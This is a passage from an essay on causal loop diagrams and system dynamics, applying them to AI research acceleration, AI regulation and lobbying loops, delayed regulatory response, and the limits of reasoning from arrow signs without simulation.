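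Coding figures are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research overall. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days produced code that would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something different. Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains why faster coding need not speed up research by the same amount. For example, if half of a project is work that AI doesn't speed up, even instant coding can only double the pace.

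Other recent work suggests that the loop's strength will remain hard to estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its coding agents' research performance as uneven. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The METR result is good evidence for the arrow from AI capability to AI research, at least at one company, but weaker evidence that the loop is strong enough for explosive growth. Handing tasks to AI speeds up progress even when returns are diminishing, and the pace may fall back once the handover is complete. Distinguishing this temporary boost from explosive growth would require checking whether progress kept accelerating after AI had taken over most of the research.

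### From public harm to regulation

Governments might slow these loops down. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a system dynamics model of how that could happen. The model has a bottom layer called reality, which contains technology and markets. These affect a layer called perception, where people notice present harms and worry about future ones. Perception affects a third layer, response, where companies, activists and governments struggle over regulation, and regulation then acts back on the technology. In simplified form, its main loops are:

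- **Capability growth:** [AI capability] →(+) investment and research tools →(+) AI progress →(+) [AI capability]
- **Regulation:** [AI capability] →(+) harm →(+) public grievance →(+) regulation →(−) AI progress →(+) [AI capability]
- **Lobbying:** [AI capability] →(+) economic dependence on AI →(+) lobbying →(−) regulation →(−) AI progress →(+) [AI capability]

The regulation loop is balancing and the other two are reinforcing. More capable AI therefore leads to regulation and also increases the money available for lobbying against it.

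The team also describes safety research as a balancing loop, because AI can help with it and it counteracts the danger from AI. In the diagram, though, better AI helps safety research, which gives people more control over AI and so reduces harm. Less harm means less public grievance and less regulation, which lets AI progress faster. This path has two minus signs, so it reinforces AI capability. Safety research still reduces harm, but a reader who saw only the word "balancing" could wrongly conclude that it slows AI down.

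The team first tried to build the simulation directly in Insight Maker, an online modelling tool, but produced detailed parts that didn't fit together. It made more progress after writing the loops as stories in plain English. One group searched the research literature for evidence for and against the stories, while another drew maps of how the stories connected. The team then turned the maps into a simulation. It included a variable only if it helped complete a loop in one of the stories, and each story had to concern regulation that limits AI capabilities and have some research behind it.

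Every quantity runs from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The common scale simplifies the arithmetic, but it's hard to say what evidence would show that public grievance was 0.4 instead of 0.6. The model also replaces individual scandals with a smooth rate of incidents, even though a single disaster might change the law more than years of smaller harms.

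The team answers the charge of false precision by arguing that choosing numbers made it less confident, because assumptions that had seemed harmless became uncomfortable once somebody had to give them a value. It uses the simulation mainly as a consistency check and reconsiders the logic if the output looks implausible. This is a reasonable defence of the exercise as a way of thinking, but a model that its builders correct until it matches their expectations can't confirm those expectations. The team says limited time and software have so far kept it from doing a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the numbers across plausible ranges to see which results hold.

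Its main practical conclusion is that the path from harm to regulation has many steps, each of which takes time and loses some of the pressure to regulate. If there were five steps and each passed on 70% of the pressure it received, only about 17% would reach the end. This is why the team thinks modest transparency laws could matter if they help the government respond faster to later incidents. Some steps could instead add pressure, for example if the public overreacts to an incident or politicians do more than voters demand.

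### Can the limits keep up?

The team also built a much smaller model with a growing capacity and a limiter meant to restrain it. The result depends on how fast the gap between the two feeds the limiter, compared with how fast capacity accelerates. Capacity grows exponentially if the limiter's rate is lower, grows in a straight line if the rates are equal, and levels off if the limiter's rate is higher.

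A simple pair of equations reproduces all three outcomes. Let $C$ be capacity, $L$ the limiter and $G = C - L$ the gap. If the gap drives capacity at rate $a$ and the limiter at rate $k$, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = aG, \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = kG, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = (a-k)G$$

$G$ is the part of AI capability that regulation doesn't yet restrain. Suppose $a$ is 0.5 a year, and capacity and the gap both start at 1.

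| Limiter's rate $k$ | Capacity after 10 years | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | About 23 | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 6 | Growth in a straight line |
| 1 | 2 | No further growth |

The takeoff loops matter here because they could change $a$. If AI research assistance doubled $a$ from 0.5 to 1, a government with a $k$ of 1 would no longer stop the growth but would only keep it linear.

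According to the team, the other quantities in this small model affect only the timing and the final level. That is no longer true once the limiter reacts late. Suppose $k$ is 1 and the limiter responds to the gap as it was $\tau$ years earlier, so that

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = aG(t) - kG(t-\tau)$$

With no response to anything before the start and a delay of one year, capacity climbs to about 2.6 in the third year before settling back to 2. With a delay of two years, it reaches about 5.8 after nearly five years and then swings up and down by larger and larger amounts. The dividing line is

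$$\tau = \frac{\arccos(a/k)}{\sqrt{k^2-a^2}}$$

which is about 1.2 years for these values. The growing swings belong to the linear equations and are not a forecast. They eventually push capacity below zero, which is impossible, and real governments would change their behaviour long before that. The early overshoot is easier to take seriously, since capacity keeps growing while the limiter responds to old information.

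A stronger response makes a delay more likely to cause growing swings. If $k$ rises from 1 to 2, the longest delay that avoids them falls from about 1.2 years to 0.7, because the government reacts more forcefully to a gap that has already changed. A delay mark on the arrow from public grievance to regulation doesn't show whether the delay is long enough to cause these swings.

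## What a diagram can show without simulation

System dynamicists have argued since the early 1980s about how useful a causal loop diagram is without a simulation. Geoff Coyle, who had worked in the field for more than 30 years, thought it could be very useful. In *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics* (1999), he agreed that nobody can reliably infer a complex diagram's behaviour by looking at it. But he thought some problems were so uncertain that a simulation might do no better, and might mislead people by looking more exact.

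One difficulty is how to combine "soft" influences. A modeller might calculate a company's new orders as a basic rate multiplied by factors for customer satisfaction, quality and price. If each factor is 0.5, orders fall to an eighth of the basic rate. But if only the worst factor matters to customers, orders fall to half the basic rate. The diagram is the same in both cases, so the modeller has to guess the rule for combining the factors as well as their values.

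Coyle also criticised a 1977 simulation of the collapse of Maya civilisation in the 9th century. In the theory behind it, the ruling elite responded to threats to its prestige by building monuments. This took workers away from farming, and the resulting hunger led the elite to build even more. Coyle found the diagram of this theory useful because it showed that the theory could explain a collapse. But the simulation needed numbers that nobody had, such as the period over which the elite averaged its monument building (the modellers chose 75 years). In the simulation, about 3 million people died within ten years and the Maya went extinct, but millions of their descendants live in Guatemala.

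This example can also support the case for simulation. The simulation showed that, at least with those numbers, nothing in the diagram stopped the deaths before extinction, even though the diagram had looked like a good explanation. A researcher could then ask what was missing, such as labourers walking away from the monuments.

Homer and Oliva (2001) replied to Coyle in *Maps and models in system dynamics* that simulation nearly always adds value, because people can test a simulation formally and can rarely draw reliable conclusions about behaviour from a map alone. In the TNO study of autonomous weapons, for example, the diagram suggested that a build-up would almost always escalate, but in most simulated runs it didn't. Homer and Oliva also argued that even when the uncertainty is too great for a firm conclusion, a simulation can indicate what information would make one possible.

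In *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, Coyle (2001) said that he and Homer and Oliva agreed on a good deal. He still thought that simulation might not be worth the effort, and that putting numbers on several poorly understood relationships at once could do more harm than good. He also pointed out that both sides relied largely on personal experience and anecdotes.

Some researchers choose not to simulate because, according to *Why we do not always simulate* by de Gooyert, Bleijenbergh and colleagues, a diagram can show how a group of people understands a problem. If a diagram is meant to show how officials see the AI race, the right test is to ask them whether they recognise their own views in it, and a simulation would be irrelevant. This seems right, but such a diagram is evidence about what officials believe, and an AI race could still turn out differently.

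In *Bridging the Divide*, Clancy and Zaini list five defining features of simulation models and argue that causal loop diagrams share all of them except mathematical equations, which readers replace with "mental equations". But this difference matters a great deal for predicting behaviour, because people are bad at solving such equations in their heads.

### How well people reason about stocks

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub dynamics*, tested whether people can infer how a very simple system behaves. They showed MIT graduate students a picture of a bathtub and a graph of its inflow and outflow, and asked them to sketch how the amount of water changed. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, reports that only 36% got it right in a version with a constant outflow, even with generous marking. Many drew a water level that copied the shape of the flow.

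In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) checked whether students just couldn't read graphs. They gave 173 students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. All had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
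| When did the most people enter? | 96% |
| When did the most people leave? | 95% |
| When were the most people in the store? | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the store? | 31% |

The third question requires no arithmetic. The store fills as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest where the two lines cross. But 29% of students chose the moment when the store was filling fastest. In further experiments, simpler graphs, more familiar settings and better incentives didn't remove the problem.

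These results are strong evidence that educated people misjudge stocks, even in the store problem, which has no feedback loops or delays. They are weaker evidence about diagrams, because the students were reading graphs, had about ten minutes and were just starting a course on the subject. They also don't show that people need simulation to avoid the mistake, since anyone could solve the store problem by keeping a running total on paper.

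Few studies have tested whether loop diagrams themselves improve reasoning. Frantz, Blotner and Petersen (2025), in *How Do We Measure and Increase Systems Thinking?*, found that people who built causal models rated their own systems thinking more highly afterwards but did no better on measures of performance. This is a reason to distrust praise from people who have just attended a workshop. Azad and Moore, engineering education researchers at the University of Toronto, note that most published evaluations of systems thinking workshops rely on such self-reports.

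*Do causal loop diagrams stimulate the use of information and systems thinking?* reports a study in which police and municipal staff thought aloud about juvenile crime, some after seeing the diagram first and others after reading a text first. With only 14 participants, the study could only have detected a very large effect. In *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, Schaffernicht says business students misread the signs on arrows so often that he recommends banning the diagrams from teaching and leaving them to experienced modellers. That is one teacher's experience, and there is little evidence either way on whether the diagrams help.

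### What the signs can prove

Mathematicians have proved that some features of a system's behaviour follow from the signs of the arrows alone. Their theorems apply to differential equations in which each stock's rate of change depends on the current sizes of the stocks. To use them, one has to redraw the diagram with only the stocks and sign each arrow according to a stock's effect on its own or another stock's rate of change.

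This can change the diagram a lot. In the first section's example, installed chips are the only stock, so loops R1 and B1 merge into a single arrow from installed chips to themselves. The arrow's sign changes from positive to negative when B1 becomes stronger than R1.

The biologist René Thomas, who was studying how genes regulate each other, proposed in 1981 that a system can have several steady states only if it contains a reinforcing loop. This matters for claims about tipping points, where a push moves a system from one steady state to another.

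In a system with one stock, if a larger stock always lowers its own rate of change, that rate can be zero at no more than one level, so there is at most one steady state. For there to be two, the rate must rise with the stock somewhere between them, which means that the stock reinforces itself there.

Jean-Luc Gouzé and El Houssine Snoussi each published proofs for many stocks in 1998, assuming that no arrow changes its sign. Christophe Soulé's 2003 proof allows signs to change and requires only that the loop be reinforcing somewhere in the range of possible values. It assumes smooth equations, stocks that can each vary freely within an interval, and steady states that a tiny change to the equations could not eliminate.

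Thomas's second rule is that sustained oscillation requires a balancing loop through at least two stocks. "Sustained" means that the system returns to the same cycle after a small disturbance. Gouzé and Snoussi also proved this rule for fixed signs. A delay can supply the second stock, which is why the chip owners in the first section overshot only when they reacted late.

Both rules give conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. A system needs a reinforcing loop to have two steady states, but even with such a loop it may have only one steady state or none.

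A diagram's signs can also guarantee that a system settles after a small disturbance, whatever the numbers, but the conditions are strict. The economists James Quirk and Richard Ruppert worked out most of them in 1965:

- No stock reinforces itself.
- No two stocks affect each other with the same sign.
- No loop passes through three or more stocks, even a balancing loop.

These conditions guarantee stability if every stock also has a negative effect on itself. Clark Jeffries showed in 1974 that a further test is needed when some stocks lack this damping. Any reinforcing loop breaks one of the three conditions, so the signs in a diagram with such a loop cannot guarantee stability.

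Long balancing loops are on the list because, like the delayed limiter in the last section, they can respond too late. Suppose three stocks each shrink at a rate of 1 by themselves and affect each other in a ring with one minus sign. If the loop gain is $g$, the possible rates of growth $\lambda$ satisfy

$$(\lambda + 1)^3 + g = 0$$

The largest real part of $\lambda$ is $g^{1/3}/2 - 1$, so the system settles if $g$ is below 8 and oscillates in growing swings if $g$ is above 8. A loop with only two stocks would settle at any gain. The loop from AI capability to public grievance to regulation and back could be of this three-stock kind, because grievance and laws both accumulate.

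In the two-rival race, the only stocks are A's strength and B's strength. Each side's catch-up and cost loops combine into a minus arrow from its strength to itself, and the escalation loop becomes a plus arrow from each side's strength to the other's. Those two plus arrows break the second condition, so the signs don't guarantee that the race settles. It could settle or run away, since Richardson's equations produced both outcomes with the same signs.

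The signs in the diagram show that the rivals can't alternate forever between building up and running down, because the only loop through both stocks is reinforcing. This conclusion fails if weapons or chips take time to build, because the delay adds a stock to each catch-up loop.

### When an arrow has no fixed sign

All of this assumes that the modeller can give each arrow a sign. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a model in which stricter safety rules can make AI products either safer or less safe, so an arrow from strictness to safety could be a plus or a minus, even though a plus looks obvious.

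In its simplest version, one company makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it, for example for medical use. The maker brings the model's safety up to $s_0$, and the specialist then raises it to $s_1$. Each pays a cost equal to the square of its own contribution. Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue equals $s_1$. If the companies split this equally, their profits are

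$$\text{maker: } \frac{s_1}{2} - s_0^2, \qquad \text{specialist: } \frac{s_1}{2} - (s_1 - s_0)^2$$

A regulator can set a minimum safety level for the specialist's product, the maker's, or both. The table shows what the companies then choose.

| Minimum safety | Maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
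| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 for the maker, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A minimum of 0.4 makes the product less safe than no rule. The maker knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.4 anyway, so it stops spending on safety. When the minimum is 0.3, the maker keeps spending, because a less safe product would cost it too much revenue. In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation (0.25 each instead of about 0.19), because each can count on the other to invest.

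Sterman recommends splitting an arrow with an ambiguous sign into separate causal paths, but splitting this one in two only partly removes the ambiguity. Stricter rules for the specialist never reduce the specialist's contribution, but they first cut the maker's contribution to zero and then raise it slightly, so the path through the maker still has no fixed sign.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum just below the unregulated level backfires for any revenue split that gives both companies a share. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of investment and that the rule covers only the specialist. The result shows that a plus sign on "regulation" is unjustified until the modeller has specified whom the rule covers and how strict it is. It isn't evidence that any actual AI law has backfired.

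Coyle had the same problem with a diagram of hospital care for elderly psychiatric patients. Longer treatment delays a patient's return to hospital up to a point, but beyond that it can make patients return sooner because they become used to institutional life. He marked such arrows "+/−". The mark is accurate, but a loop containing such an arrow could be either reinforcing or balancing, and the theorems that need fixed signs no longer apply.

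### What the boundary leaves out

A diagram with correct signs can still lead to a wrong conclusion if it leaves out something important. Sterman gives an example from a debate about whether minerals can run out. The energy economist Morris Adelman argued that they can't, because investment constantly adds to the reserves that companies have found. A diagram of this view has two balancing loops acting on a single stock, proven reserves. When reserves fall, prices rise, which encourages exploration and the use of substitutes.

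Sterman's version adds a stock of undiscovered minerals. Each discovery leaves less to find, so exploration gets harder and more expensive. The original loops are still there, but the diagram now allows for depletion, which the narrower diagram excluded by assumption. Determining whether depletion comes before a good substitute requires evidence.

Sterman illustrated this with US oil production, which had peaked in 1970 and was still falling in 2002. Shale drilling later reversed the decline, and output passed its old record in 2018. The wider diagram allowed for better technology, but it couldn't show how much difference it would make or when.

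Simulating a model doesn't correct mistakes in its boundary, meaning what it includes and leaves out. William Nordhaus's DICE model of 1992, an influential simulation of the economy and the climate, assumed that 36% of carbon dioxide emissions never stayed in the atmosphere and that oceans and forests could absorb unlimited amounts. Sterman argues that correcting these assumptions increases the warming from a given amount of emissions, which weakens the case for low carbon taxes. He thinks results usually depend much more on the model boundary than on the exact numbers.

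A proof that a system can't tip holds only for the system as drawn, because adding an omitted arrow can create the reinforcing loop that makes tipping possible. For example, adding lobbying to a diagram of AI regulation that contains only balancing loops might create a reinforcing one.

### Grading a diagram

Homer later suggested a compromise in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*, borrowing the idea of graded evidence from medicine. To earn an A, work must be reliably testable and have strong evidence for both its structure (such as expert interviews and studies of individual links) and its behaviour (such as a match with historical data). Work with only one kind of strong evidence gets at most a B, and work with neither gets a C.

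Nobody can formally test a map's behaviour, so a map can get at most a B. But Homer also asks advocates of simulation to accept that a poorly supported model may be no more reliable than a good map. By this standard, the TNO simulation would also get at most a B, because its two nations were imaginary and had no history to match. Models of an intelligence explosion face a similar limit, because there has never been a complete intelligence explosion to compare them with.

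One diagram often supports several claims of very different strength. A single grade for the whole diagram can hide those differences, so it helps to judge each claim separately.

| Claim | What the drawing can contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This loop exists | A closed path of arrows that people can dispute link by link | Evidence that each cause affects the next, preferably from experiments, and that the signs hold over the relevant range |
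| Tipping is possible | A reinforcing loop, without which the system as drawn can't have several steady states | Evidence that the loop is strong enough to create a second stable state, and a check for omitted loops |
| Growth will run away | A reinforcing loop that could drive the growth | Estimates of loop gain, including how it changes as returns diminish and limits tighten |
| It will happen by a certain date | The steps that have to come first | Measured stocks, rates and delays, in a simulation tested against past data that gives a range of dates |
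| This policy works best | The loops that each policy would affect, including unwanted ones | Simulations of the rival policies across plausible numbers and boundaries, with their costs and people's reactions included |
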